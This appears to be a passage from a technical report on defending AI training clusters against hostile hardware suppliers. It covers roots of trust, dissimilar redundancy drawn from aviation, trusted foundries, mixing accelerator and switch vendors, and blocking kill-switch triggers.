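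An attacker who broke the signature method wouldn't have to steal a key. The weaknesses announced in December 2026 might affect ECDSA, an older public-key method that Nvidia's GB200 switch trays use to sign their reports. Caliptra's current specification combines ECDSA with ML-DSA, a post-quantum method, in each certificate. This protects against a break of ECDSA as long as the verifier checks both signatures.

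### A checklist for independence

| Item | Question to ask | Answer that supports independence |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Who designed the root of trust? | A company other than the accelerator's designer, with a design that outsiders can review |
| Foundry | Which factory made it? | One that made neither the accelerator nor the network card |
| Keys | Who generates the secrets and signs the certificates? | The operator, with randomness from an unaffected chip |
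| Power | Can the accelerator or its board controller switch it off? | No, because it has its own supply and reset line |
| Path to the verifier | Which chips can block or alter its reports? | None from the accelerator's foundry |

A security block integrated into an accelerator is always made at the same foundry as the accelerator. A separate chip can come from a different foundry, but an operator considering OpenTitan would have to ask which factory makes the wafers for Nuvoton's OpenTitan chips.

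A physically separate root of trust can still depend on one company. For Nvidia's GB200 switch tray, Nvidia provides the root of trust, the certificates and the list of approved hashes. According to Nvidia's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)*, these roots of trust don't support attestation certificates from anyone else. By contrast, the ConnectX-9 network card has slots for the customer's own certificates, according to Nvidia's *ConnectX-9 Certificates*. The Open Compute Project, an industry group, is working on a standard way for operators to issue their own device identities.

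The tray's reports reach the verifier through the board controller. A hostile controller can't alter a signed report without detection, but it can withhold one. One of the tray's interfaces lets the verifier omit the random number, in which case the controller generates it. A hostile controller could then replay an old report, so the verifier should always supply its own number.

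## What aircraft and defense systems show about dissimilar computers

Aircraft makers have to plan for a flaw that disables every computer of one type at once. Their main protection is dissimilar redundancy, which means doing the same job on computers of different designs so that they are unlikely to fail in the same way. Aviation has decades of experience with this method, but mostly against accidental flaws. Defense agencies and arms-control researchers have worked more directly on hostile chips.

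### Nine lanes in a Boeing 777

On a Boeing 777, three primary flight computers read the positions of the pilots' controls and calculate how far each wing and tail surface should move. They send the commands to four simpler, mostly analog units that drive the actuators. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes each computer as a channel with three lanes. One lane uses an Intel 80486 processor, one a Motorola 68040 and one an AMD 29050. Boeing's target is no more than one failure of these computers that could prevent a safe landing in ten billion flight hours.

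Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, explains how the system selects commands and shuts off lanes:

1. All three lanes in a channel calculate the same commands at the same time. One of them, the master lane, normally transmits the channel's data.
2. The lanes compare their results. If one lane produces a wrong output, the other two declare it failed.
3. Each channel compares its command for an actuator with those of the other two channels and selects the middle value.
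4. Each channel sends the selected value, so the actuator units receive identical commands.

If the channels calculate 4.0, 4.1 and 9.0 degrees for a control surface, the system selects the middle value, 4.1. This rule is the coordinate-wise median with three workers, so it tolerates one bad channel but not two.

The 777 is allowed to carry passengers for up to ten days with two failed lanes, if they are in different channels, or one day with a whole channel failed. In the aircraft's most basic control mode, the actuator units do not use commands from the flight computers.

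If every Intel processor on the aircraft were compromised, each channel would have one compromised lane and two others that could outvote it. But if the Intel lane were the master in all three channels, all three might send false commands before the other lanes reacted. A designer worried about tampering should therefore use a different processor type for the master lane in each channel.

The 777's processors came from three companies that ran their own chip factories at the time. AMD now relies on TSMC, which also makes Nvidia's GPUs, so buying accelerators from different companies no longer guarantees different foundries.

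Boeing varied the software less. Different teams wrote the programs for the three lanes, but all used the Ada programming language. On an earlier project, the teams had asked so many questions about the requirements that Boeing's Y. C. Yeh considered their independence irreparably compromised. Ashmore and colleagues conclude that most of the dissimilarity in the 777 comes from the processors and the compilers they require.

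Different processors also don't help if they all receive the same false input. Johnson and Holloway describe a 777 that went out of control for a time on a flight from Australia to Malaysia in 2005. A software flaw had let the flight computers receive data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. In a training cluster, corrupted text or a tampered checkpoint could likewise cause errors on every type of accelerator.

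### Airbus pairs and the Space Shuttle's backup

Airbus uses pairs of computing channels instead of voting among three. In each flight computer of the A320, which entered service in 1988, one channel calculates the commands and the other monitors them. If their results differ by more than a threshold for longer than a set time, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. One computer is enough to control the aircraft.

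The A320 has two types of flight control computer, built by different manufacturers around different processors. Within each type, the command and monitoring channels run different software, so there are four programs in all. Later Airbus models also have two types, one simpler than the other, according to *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, 2005).

This variety proved useful during the A320's first 1.5 million flight hours. The air conditioning failed on one aircraft, and both computers of one type stopped because they contained parts from a batch that couldn't tolerate the heat. The computers of the other type took over. A kill switch inserted by a foundry in one type of processor would have much the same effect.

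The monitors can also shut down healthy computers. In June 2020, all three primary computers of an Airbus A330 disconnected almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei. The pilots lost the thrust reversers, ground spoilers and automatic brakes, and stopped the aircraft about 30 feet before the end of the runway. According to Aviation Safety Network's summary of the investigation, the command and monitoring channels were running slightly out of step, so their rudder orders differed by more than the threshold when the pilot moved the pedals. Control passed to the next computer, which had the same problem, and then to the last. No other failure of this kind had been reported in more than 8.7 million flights with the software. *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?* (Daniels, 2022) attributes the incident to the difficulty of getting computers to agree when they receive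 conflicting information.

The Space Shuttle used different software on identical computers. During critical phases, four of its five computers normally ran the primary flight software, while the fifth ran a backup program. *Data Processing*, a NASA description of the system, calls the two programs "essentially independent." It also says that the computers got identical sensor readings, without depending on each other for control, by listening on the same connection when one of them requested data from a sensor.

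| System | Main differences between computers | Effect if every processor of one type is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 777 | Processors and compilers | Two honest lanes in each channel can outvote the hostile one |
| Airbus A320 | Processors and software | The other type can take over, but only if the hostile computers stop or their channels disagree |
| Space Shuttle | Software | Every computer is affected |

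In the A320, both channels of a computer use the same type of processor, so a trojan in that processor could make them give the same false command. Their different software would make this harder, but comparing the channels couldn't rule it out.

### When independently written programs fail together

The case for dissimilar computers depends on how often they fail at the same time. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this for software in their 1986 journal article *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

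Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same mistakes from all of them. The researchers then ran the programs on one million simulated cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a carefully tested reference program. An earlier experiment had recorded false failures because programs added numbers in different orders, so the students had to use a supplied function that compared numbers with limited precision.

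Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct in more than 99.9 percent of cases. But in some cases as many as eight failed together, and at the 99 percent confidence level, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

On average, one program failed in about 700 of the million cases, and a group of three that voted failed in about 40. If programs with the average failure rate p had failed independently, at least two of three would have failed together with a probability of about 3p², or in about 1.5 of the million cases. Voting therefore made the system about 17 times more reliable, instead of the more than 400 times expected from independent failures. The mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs were often in unrelated parts of the programs.

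Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at UCLA, and his former students blamed the results on inexperienced programmers, poor development methods and too little testing. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson objected that the critics' own experiments hadn't measured whether failures were independent. They also pointed to a NASA project with 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics preferred. Voting among three programs reduced the average failure rate from about 6,000 to 200 per million, but the failures again weren't independent. Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, both helped write the later paper on that project, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues' *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991).

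After the replies, voting still had a real benefit, but designers could no longer assume how large it was. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. A single computer would take more than a million years to accumulate ten billion hours of operation. The aviation software standard DO-178C treats dissimilar programs as an additional precaution, partly because engineers usually can't measure how dissimilar the programs are.

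The question has returned because language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes. But versions written by the same model might share its characteristic mistakes, which an operator would have to consider when using one model to write the software for several types of accelerator.

Dissimilar processors protect better against trojans than against honest mistakes. Two teams may both make mistakes on the same difficult input, but two foundries are very unlikely to insert matching trojans by chance. Matching trojans would need a common cause, such as a shared circuit block, a compromised design tool or a state that can pressure both companies. The operator can investigate some of these connections before buying. Li and Skadron (2015) point out in *TMR* that identical processors offer no such protection.

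### Trusted foundries and split manufacturing

The US Department of Defense mainly tried to keep hostile manufacturers out of its supply chain. Under its Trusted Foundry program, a commercial factory makes chips to the department's designs on its normal production lines. The department used the supplier's background to judge whether to trust it. The Defense Science Board (2017), which advises the department, explains why this approach became hard to sustain.

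The main problem was cost, since a modern chip factory took $3 billion to $5 billion to build and about $1 billion a year to run. It had to start about 500 wafers a day to keep its process stable, far more than defense orders could use. The department bought less than 1 percent of the world's custom chips. The board concluded that the department couldn't afford its own leading-edge foundry and should use a commercial one, with a long-term strategy that didn't rely "exclusively on trust."

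The board also saw incidents that may have been failed attempts to insert malicious components into critical weapons systems. It gave no details, so its report doesn't establish that any foundry tampered with a chip.

Split manufacturing is one way to use a foundry without fully trusting it. One factory makes the transistors, and another adds the wiring that connects them. The first factory then has trouble working out what each transistor does, and so which ones to alter. The second can infer much of the design, so it has to be trustworthy, but its equipment costs less. In 2017, the board still considered split manufacturing a research project and recommended further work on a complete demonstration.

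Split manufacturing would make it harder to design a precise trojan, such as the change to a random number generator that Becker and colleagues demonstrated. But it would protect less against crude sabotage, because a factory can make a transistor wear out early without knowing what the transistor does. A cluster operator can't apply the method to a finished GPU. The chip's designer and both factories would have to adopt it.

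The board worried more about stolen designs than altered chips. It thought that the smallest-scale chips were so difficult to make that even a sophisticated attacker would probably fail to alter them, and that the risk might be acceptable even at some foreign factories. The board presented no experiment to support this view. The difficulty is also little reassurance if the attacker controls the foundry, because its engineers already know how to make such chips.

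### What "zero trust" means for a chip

The policy then moved toward "zero trust," an approach from network security. The system checks every request, even from users and devices already inside the network, grants only the access needed, and keeps monitoring. NDIA's *Zero Trust for Hardware Supply Chains* (2021), a paper from a defense industry association, applies the same principles to chips. The buyer assumes that an adversary is already in the supply chain, records where each part came from and who handled it, tests it repeatedly, and accepts it only if the evidence is strong enough for the part's intended use. The department calls this use of evidence "quantifiable assurance."

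The method assumes that measurements can show whether a chip is safe. They can expose a counterfeit or a part swapped during shipping, but they are much weaker evidence that no trojan was inserted at the legitimate factory, because a chip with such a trojan has genuine records and may test normally. A number calculated from such evidence could make the buyer more confident without making the chip safer.

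In its paper, NDIA called zero trust for hardware unproven and immature, with unknown costs and effectiveness, and wanted it to supplement trusted foundries rather than replace them. Two of the paper's principal authors worked for GlobalFoundries, which makes chips under the trusted foundry program, so the paper's support for keeping the program isn't impartial. Still, its doubts about measurement are consistent with how hard chips are to inspect.

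For a training cluster, the most useful part of zero trust is limiting what a chip can do after installation. An operator can restrict its network connections, memory access and keys even if no test can show that it is clean.

### Electronics that rivals could both trust

Nuclear arms control poses an even harder version of this problem. An inspector may want to confirm that an object is a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but the owner can't let the inspector see the detailed measurements because they could reveal the weapon's design. Researchers have therefore tried to build devices that take the measurements and display only whether the object passes. The owner must be sure that the device doesn't leak secrets, and the inspector must be sure that it doesn't report a false pass.

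According to Cankaya, three decades of this work produced only extremely simple chips that both sides could trust. Researchers at Princeton, for example, built a prototype around the 6502, a 1975 processor with a few thousand transistors. A Rubin GPU has tens of millions of times as many.

Simple devices are easier to check against their designs, but neither side can prove that a complex chip has no hidden function. Even a device that only reads data from an optical fiber needs a complex signal processor to turn the light into bits.

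Cankaya recommends giving up on accelerators that all parties trust, so each party in his design rechecks the work on its own hardware. A cluster operator has an easier task because only one party has to trust the equipment.

### Why training is different from flying

A flight computer calculates a small set of commands, which other computers can compare in full, whereas one training step in the Llama example produces a gradient of 405 billion values. Two more flight computers cost little compared with an airliner, but two more sets of accelerators would triple a training cluster's largest expense. Supporting several types of accelerator would add to that. An operator could more easily afford to use voting for small, critical tasks, such as issuing keys or controlling an outgoing gateway. Three simple chips from unrelated foundries could perform these tasks much as the 777's lanes do.

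Training also has looser deadlines than flight. An aircraft needs a correct command immediately, so it needs a third computer to settle a disagreement between two. A training cluster can pause when two different chips disagree, and engineers can find out which is right before they restart from a checkpoint. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and any disagreement turned the lights red. *Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in multi-channel systems* (Yeh, 2005) proposes flight computers with two dissimilar lanes in each channel, which can detect an error but not outvote it. If one processor type were hostile in every channel, all the channels might shut down, which would be dangerous in the air but usually tolerable in training.

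Small numerical differences are harder to manage in training than in aircraft. The 777's channels regularly adjust their calculations to keep them from drifting apart. Two training runs on different accelerators also drift apart because each weight update carries earlier rounding differences forward, so the operator has to start both runs from the same saved state before each comparison. If the chips' arithmetic differs, the comparison will still need a tolerance for small mismatches or an emulator that reproduces one chip's arithmetic.

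The Airbus practice of ignoring brief disagreements doesn't transfer well either. A false command that lasts a fraction of a second may hardly move a heavy control surface. But a false gradient changes the weights even if it lasts only one step, and later correct gradients may not undo the damage. An attacker who knew that the monitor ignored brief errors would also keep every error short enough to avoid detection.

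Aviation's failure estimates don't account for an opponent who studies the voting rule. A tampered chip could keep its errors below the threshold, and it could also help vote out a sound chip. If a foundry had tampered with two of the 777's three processor types, the lanes using them could agree on a false result and declare the third lane failed in every channel. A cluster that automatically removes outvoted chips has the same weakness, so engineers should confirm which type is wrong before removing any.

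## Mixing accelerator, switch and foundry suppliers in one cluster

An operator that wants dissimilar chips has few suppliers to choose from. Before paying for variety, it has to find out which parts of their supply chains differ.

### Seven layers of supply

| Layer | What a hostile supplier could affect | Who usually chooses the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Every chip of its designs, whichever foundry makes them | Operator |
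| Foundry | Every design it manufactures | Chip designer |
| Memory | Data in the accelerator's HBM | Chip designer |
| Packaging | Parts hidden or swapped inside the package | Chip designer |
| Network card | Traffic entering and leaving the server | Operator |
| Switch | Traffic that crosses it | Operator for scale-out, accelerator designer for scale-up |
| Firmware | Every device that loads it | Device vendor |

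The operator directly controls only a few of these choices. Packaging, for example, joins the processor and its memory in one unit. A packaging plant can't redesign transistors, but it could add or swap a part. Intel sells packaging as well as chip manufacturing. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure cloud business will use Intel's packaging under an expanded deal.

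One company can also appear in several layers. Samsung sells HBM and runs a foundry. SK Hynix, another HBM manufacturer, agreed in 2024 to have TSMC make the logic chip at the base of its next memory stacks.

### Different brands from the same factory

AMD, Nvidia and other designers of accelerators and switch chips rely on TSMC. The table includes some older chips, with their years, to show how widespread the overlap is.

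| Chip | Use | Designer | Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | Training and running models | Nvidia | TSMC |
| Instinct accelerators | Training and running models | AMD | TSMC |
| Gaudi 3 (2024) | Training and running models | Intel | TSMC |
| Maia 100 (2023) | Training and running models | Microsoft | TSMC |
| Groq 3 LPX | Running finished models | Nvidia | Samsung |
| AI5 | Self-driving cars | Tesla | TSMC and Samsung |
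| Tomahawk 5 (2022) | Scale-out switch | Broadcom | TSMC |
| NVSwitch, third generation (2022) | Scale-up switch | Nvidia | TSMC |

Samsung is the main alternative to TSMC so far. It mass-produces Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX chip on a 4-nanometer process (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung Foundry begins full mass production of Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX chip*). TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* cites a Nikkei Asia report that Google, Nvidia, Tesla, AMD and BYD have placed orders with Samsung or are negotiating with it.

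Intel is further behind. Its first outside customer for the 18A generation chose a version called 18A-P, which entered small-batch production in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). Intel plans high-volume production of the next generation, 14A, in 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*). Eight large chip designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, are reportedly evaluating 14A (TechSpot, *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm*). If several of them moved to Intel, their chips would share a factory again.

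Tesla has taken a different approach by having two foundries make the same chip. Samsung's version reached tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in July 2026, months after TSMC's (Shilov, 2026, *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*). Samsung will make it in Taylor, Texas, on a 2-nanometer process (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*). A training accelerator made this way would be very useful for detecting tampering by a foundry. If both versions kept the same arithmetic circuits, they could run the same software and give identical results, so the operator could compare the results bit by bit. The comparison would not reveal a trojan that the designer had put in both versions.

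### The odds with two suppliers

Suppose each designer has a 2 percent chance of being compromised, each foundry has a 1 percent chance, and these events are independent. Assume also that if a company is compromised, every accelerator it designs or manufactures is hostile. The percentages are illustrative, because nobody has the data to estimate them.

Suppose each designer has a 2 percent chance of being compromised, each foundry has a 1 percent chance, and these events are independent. With one designer and one foundry, the chance that the accelerators are hostile is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or 2.98 percent. If two designers use the same foundry, both accelerator types are hostile if the foundry is compromised or both designers are, which has a probability of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02², or 1.04 percent. If the designers use separate foundries, the chance that both types are hostile is 0.0298², or 0.09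 percent.

| Source of the accelerators | Chance that all are hostile | Chance that at least one type is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| One designer, one foundry | 2.98% | 2.98% |
| One designer, two foundries | 2.01% | 3.95% |
| Two designers, one foundry | 1.04% | 4.92% |
| Two designers, two foundries | 0.09% | 5.87% |

Using two designers with separate foundries makes it about 34 times less likely that every accelerator is hostile. This helps against kill switches and false results, because if one type is hostile, the other can keep working or produce results that disagree. But it nearly doubles the chance that at least one type is hostile. If both types can read all the weights, a single hostile type can steal them if it can get the data out of the building. An operator who mainly fears theft may therefore be safer with one supplier and strict limits on outgoing data.

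The 0.09 percent figure depends heavily on the two designers being compromised independently. If both use the same design tool, and that tool has a 0.5 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that all accelerators are hostile rises to 0.59 percent, with most of that risk coming from the shared tool.

In *SecCheck*, Kalayappan and Sarangi consider it too risky to assume that two vendors won't collude. They propose checking fast, untrusted processor cores with slower cores from a trusted manufacturer. With trusted cores half as fast as the untrusted ones, the best schedules slowed programs by 10 to 17 percent on average, but the design needed a lot of extra chip area and power. Trusted accelerators would probably be much less than half as fast as untrusted ones, so a training cluster would need sampling or algebraic checks instead.

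### Three ways to arrange the accelerators

The operator also has to decide where each supplier's accelerators go. The table assumes two suppliers, one of them hostile.

| Arrangement | Weights the hostile supplier's chips hold | Gradients they can corrupt | If they all stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both suppliers in every replica, each with its own layers | Those of its layers | All | Every replica stops |
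| One supplier per replica | All | Those of its replicas, and possibly the total | The other replicas can continue |
| A separate cluster and model for each supplier | All those of its model | All those of its model | The other cluster continues |

Putting both suppliers in every replica is the worst arrangement for reliability, because each replica needs both suppliers' chips to work. But it makes stealing the complete model harder. If the suppliers use separate foundries, both types of accelerator have to be hostile, which has a 0.09 percent chance in the example. Part of a model may still be valuable, though. A hostile accelerator also receives activations from the other supplier's layers, which a thief might use to train replacements for the missing layers.

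If each replica uses a single supplier's accelerators, the operator can compare gradients across suppliers, but a robust rule can outvote one supplier only if there are at least three independent suppliers. Every supplier's accelerators hold a full copy of the weights, so the chance that a hostile accelerator type has access to them is 5.87 percent.

With separate clusters, that chance stays at 2.98 percent for each model, but it rises to 5.87 percent if the operator copies the model to the second cluster to check results. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) describes runs in which each whole data center acts as a single replica. Two clusters joined this way train one model together, and each has all the weights.

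A developer can use several chip families without mixing them in one run. Anthropic, for example, announced in October 2025 that it used Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. If each run stays on one family, the developer has other chips to fall back on, but the variety doesn't help check results within a run.

### Training runs on several vendors' chips

*Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *MemX* (Meng, Sun and Zhu, 2026) all describe training language models across accelerators from different vendors. In all three, every replica included every chip type, and each type ran its own layers.

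| Experiment | Accelerators | Parameters | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 8 Nvidia H200 and 8 AMD MI325X | 8 billion; 7 billion | 98.2%; 94.4% of an Nvidia-only system |
| Tang and colleagues | 768 of three types | 100 billion | 90% or 109% of the types' combined separate throughput |
| Tang and colleagues | 1,024 of four types | 100 billion | 77% or 104% of the types' combined separate throughput |
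| Meng and colleagues, with a poor division of layers | Two vendors' GPUs | 7 billion | 35% of the vendors' combined separate throughput |

The Nvidia-only system had eight GPUs and the mixed one had 16, so Hu and colleagues' percentages are presumably per GPU. The mixed system was slightly faster than an AMD-only one. Mixing therefore reduced speed by less than 2 percent compared with the average of the two single-vendor systems.

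Tang and colleagues got the lower figures with the same batch of 2 million tokens per step that each chip type had processed alone. Part of this loss probably came from spreading the same amount of text over three or four times as many chips. They got the higher figures by enlarging the batch in proportion to the number of chips. Throughput could exceed 100 percent because chips with more memory handled the early layers, which need more memory, so other chips no longer had to recompute activations to save memory.

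Meng and colleagues' experiment shows how much the division of a model's layers between vendors' chips matters. One vendor's chips were faster but had half as much memory as the other's. Dividing the model's 32 layers by speed made the faster chips run out of memory. Dividing them by memory left those chips idle about 59 percent of the time and made the mixed system slower than either vendor's chips alone. The researchers' planning software compared 31,240 configurations in 26.5 seconds, and they estimate that measuring all of them on real hardware would take about 17 days.

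An earlier project, *HETHUB* (2024), also divided the layers between vendors. It used up to 768 accelerators, with one from AMD for every five from an unnamed vendor.

Engineers favor splitting a model's layers between suppliers because the chips then only need to pass activations from one layer to the next. With one supplier per replica, accelerators from different vendors have to join the same all-reduce, which their standard communication software doesn't support. As a result, most of the performance evidence is for splitting layers between suppliers, where one hostile chip type can corrupt every gradient.

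*HetCCL* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a mixed all-reduce can also be fast. The software moves data directly between different vendors' accelerators, and its operations on groups of accelerators reached up to 97 percent of single-vendor bandwidth. It was 17 to 19 times as fast as Gloo, an older program that copies data through the CPU's memory. Hu and colleagues' software can add up values within each vendor's group before exchanging the subtotals. If each replica used only one supplier's chips, the operator could compare these subtotals before combining them.

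### Numerical differences between vendors

Small numerical differences didn't noticeably disrupt these runs. When Tang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each of their four chip types, the loss differed from that on an Nvidia A100 by 0.39 to 1.22 percent on average. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the loss curves nearly coincided over 500 steps. These results are encouraging for model quality but are weak evidence against tampering, because the defective servers that Ma and colleagues studied also had nearly normal loss curves.

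The differences between vendors are a bigger problem for cross-checking. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) found that matrix-multiplication units differ between vendors, and even between generations from one vendor. Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100 keep 24, 25 and 26 bits, respectively, when they add up products. AMD's MI100 adds small groups of 16-bit products exactly and then rounds once. The paper concludes that software settings can't make these units give the same results on different devices. An exact comparison therefore needs an emulator, or slower software that avoids the matrix units. Zahid (2024), in *Testing GPU Numerics*, also traced some differences to the vendors' libraries of mathematical functions after running more than 600,000 tests on Nvidia and AMD GPUs.

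Khattak and colleagues also built emulators for three generations of AMD's matrix units, having already built more than ten for Nvidia's. They adjusted each AMD emulator until it matched the real chip bit for bit on 10 million sets of random inputs. An operator could run these emulators on a trusted processor to check samples of either vendor's results. Random tests would almost certainly not activate a trojan with a rare trigger, so the emulator would reproduce the chip's normal behavior, and the two would disagree if the trojan later changed a sampled result. A trojan that was always active would be harder to catch, because the researchers would have built its errors into the emulator.

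### Waiting for the slowest chip

When replicas update their weights together, the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones, as *Poseidon* (2026) explains. Suppose half the replicas use chips from supplier A and half use chips from supplier B, and B's replicas take 20 percent longer to process the same text. A's replicas are then idle for a sixth of every step, and the cluster loses about 9 percent of its potential throughput. The operator can avoid most of this loss by giving A's replicas 12 sequences for every 10 that B's get, and weighting the gradients accordingly.

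Another option is to let the groups train more independently. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a 2-billion-parameter model on eight groups of accelerators, four with one version of Google's TPU and four with another. The slowest groups were 18 percent behind the fastest, and the researchers added another 10 percent variation in speed. When every group waited for all the others, the system spent 84 percent of its time on useful work. With only a short wait for groups that were nearly ready, this rose to 100 percent and the model's average test scores were about the same. With no wait, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Both chip types came from Google, so the experiment didn't test different vendors' software.

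In this design, a program running on CPUs merges the groups' updates. It receives each group's update separately, so an operator could compare suppliers at that point. If a different foundry made the CPUs, neither the accelerator suppliers nor their foundries would control the comparison.

### The cost of a second software stack

Engineers have to maintain separate low-level programs, communication libraries and debugging tools for each vendor. Tang and colleagues standardized more than 300 operations across chips, and Wang and colleagues' communication software alone has 30,000 lines of code. Hu and colleagues report that training often froze during development and took extensive debugging to fix, even though the AMD and Nvidia libraries offer similar commands.

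The software that lets different vendors' accelerators work together runs on all of them, so a bug or back door in it could affect every replica. The operator therefore has to include it in the trusted computing base.

Shortages make mixing more attractive but limit the choice of chips. Wang and colleagues point out that buyers often can't get enough identical accelerators at once and don't want to depend on one vendor's production. Such an operator may accept whichever second brand is available, even if the same foundry makes both brands' chips. Mixing would then still reduce the risk from a hostile designer, but not the risk from the foundry.

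### The case for starting with switches

Scale-out switches are easier to diversify than accelerators. Unless the switches add up gradients, they do none of the model's arithmetic, so a second brand causes no rounding differences and needs no second set of training software. Wang and colleagues observe that accelerator servers from different vendors already use the same kind of scale-out network, although their internal links differ. Engineers would still have to test how the two switch brands handle congestion together.

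The added risk of theft is also easier to avoid, because link encryption hides the weights from a second switch supplier. The second supplier helps most against dropped or delayed packets, which encryption can't prevent.

The operator has to place the two brands on parallel paths. In a server with eight network cards, four could connect to a network built from supplier A's switches and the other four to one built from supplier B's. If all of A's switches stopped, half the bandwidth would remain, and the 15-millisecond ring all-reduce in the earlier 16-replica example would take about 30 milliseconds. But if A supplied the rack switches and B the aggregation switches above them, traffic between distant racks would depend on both suppliers. With the same illustrative odds and separate foundries, the chance that hostile switches could cut off this traffic would be 5.87 percent, while the chance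 that they could cause a complete outage with parallel networks would be 0.09 percent.

Buying from two switch brands doesn't guarantee separate foundries. Broadcom's and Nvidia's older switches, for instance, come from the same one. The operator also can't easily diversify the scale-up network, because its switches usually have to match the accelerator. Nvidia's GPUs, for example, need switches that support NVLink.

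Network cards from a single supplier can undo some of the benefit of mixing accelerators. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the accelerators came from AMD and Nvidia, but both servers used Nvidia BlueField-3 network cards. A kill switch in those cards could have disconnected both servers at once.

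## Keeping training running when chips can be switched off

Buying chips from several suppliers limits how much of a cluster one kill switch can stop. The operator can also try to keep the trigger from reaching the chip, and prepare to continue training if that fails.

### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example | What can block it | What gets past the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network message | A packet of a certain form reaches a network card | Isolated networks, gateways that rebuild messages | A packet from a hostile chip inside the cluster |
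| Data value | A certain series of tokens reaches an accelerator | Scrambling the data | Patterns that survive scrambling |
| Timer or use counter | The chip stops after 10,000 hours of operation | Power cycling, hiding the date | A count in permanent storage |
| Missing renewal signal | The chip stops unless a signed message arrives every month | Testing chips in isolation before relying on them | A deadline longer than the test |

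Network messages are the easiest triggers to keep out. The management network needs the most care because its controllers can cut a server's power or load new firmware, so an intruder there could disable servers without a trojan. It should have no route to the internet, and the operator should divide it so that no single controller can command every rack. In case D, a hostile chip inside the cluster could send the packet that shuts other chips down, but that chip would need its own trigger.

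If a chip needs renewal signals to keep running, isolating it backfires because it blocks those signals. Secretly building in this requirement would be awkward for an attacker, who would have to get renewals into every customer's cluster, and an operator could discover it by running a few chips in isolation for several months. The requirement would more plausibly come from a license or an export rule, in which case the operator can ask the vendor about it.

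### Blocking triggers without finding the trojan

Adam Waksman and Simha Sethumadhavan of Columbia University proposed disarming trojans instead of searching for them, in *Silencing Hardware Backdoors* (2011). They considered back doors that a dishonest designer, or a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks, puts into a processor's design. Their defense has three parts:

1. **Power resets.** Engineers test a circuit for a set number of clock cycles. In use, the processor cuts the circuit's power before it has run that long, so a timer that restarts from zero never gets further than it did in the test.
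2. **Scrambled inputs.** The processor encrypts values before it passes them to a unit that only stores or forwards data, so the unit never receives the value it is waiting for. Units that calculate need a transformation that the calculation preserves, or a duplicate to compare with.
3. **Broken sequences.** The processor reorders operations or inserts dummy ones, so a trigger made of several ordinary values in a row doesn't occur.

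Together these measures slowed standard benchmark programs by less than 1 percent on average. But the chip's designer has to build them in, and they don't address a foundry that alters the finished design. An operator can only apply rougher versions from outside the chip.

Power cycling applies to a whole chip, and a separate security chip can do it. Link encryption already scrambles the data that switches handle, and it also scrambles the data that network cards handle if the accelerators hold the keys.

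Accelerators need readable numbers, but the operator can choose which numbers stand for which tokens. Suppose an attacker publishes a web page containing a four-token trigger, expecting the page to end up in the training text. If a trusted computer first renumbers a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens at random, the chance that the page still produces those four numbers is about 1 in 10²⁰. Renumbering doesn't harm the model, which has to learn what each number stands for anyway. Only the accelerators with the first and last layers normally receive token numbers. The others receive activations, which depend on weights the attacker couldn't have known when the chip was made. A trigger based on repetition, such as one token recurring in a fixed rhythm, would survive the renumbering.

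### Clocks, updates and staggered restarts

A trojan set to activate on a calendar date needs a source for the date. The operator can run the cluster on a false clock and give different racks different dates, though this makes the logs confusing. Firmware updates can also reveal the date, or carry a trigger value past the network's defenses. It is safer to install an update on a few racks and wait some weeks before installing it on the rest. This delays fixes for known flaws, but the delay is less dangerous in an isolated cluster than elsewhere.

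If shutdown timers in all the chips start on the same day, the whole cluster may stop at once. In a cluster of 20,480 accelerators in 285 racks of 72, power-cycling ten racks a day restarts every rack within a month. If that pauses training for ten minutes each day, the cluster loses 0.7 percent of its time. A timer that resets when the chip loses power will then either never finish or stop only a few racks at a time, which gives engineers a warning. If the timer instead counts total operating hours, bringing racks into service over several weeks staggers the shutdowns, and spares that stay switched off don't accumulate hours.

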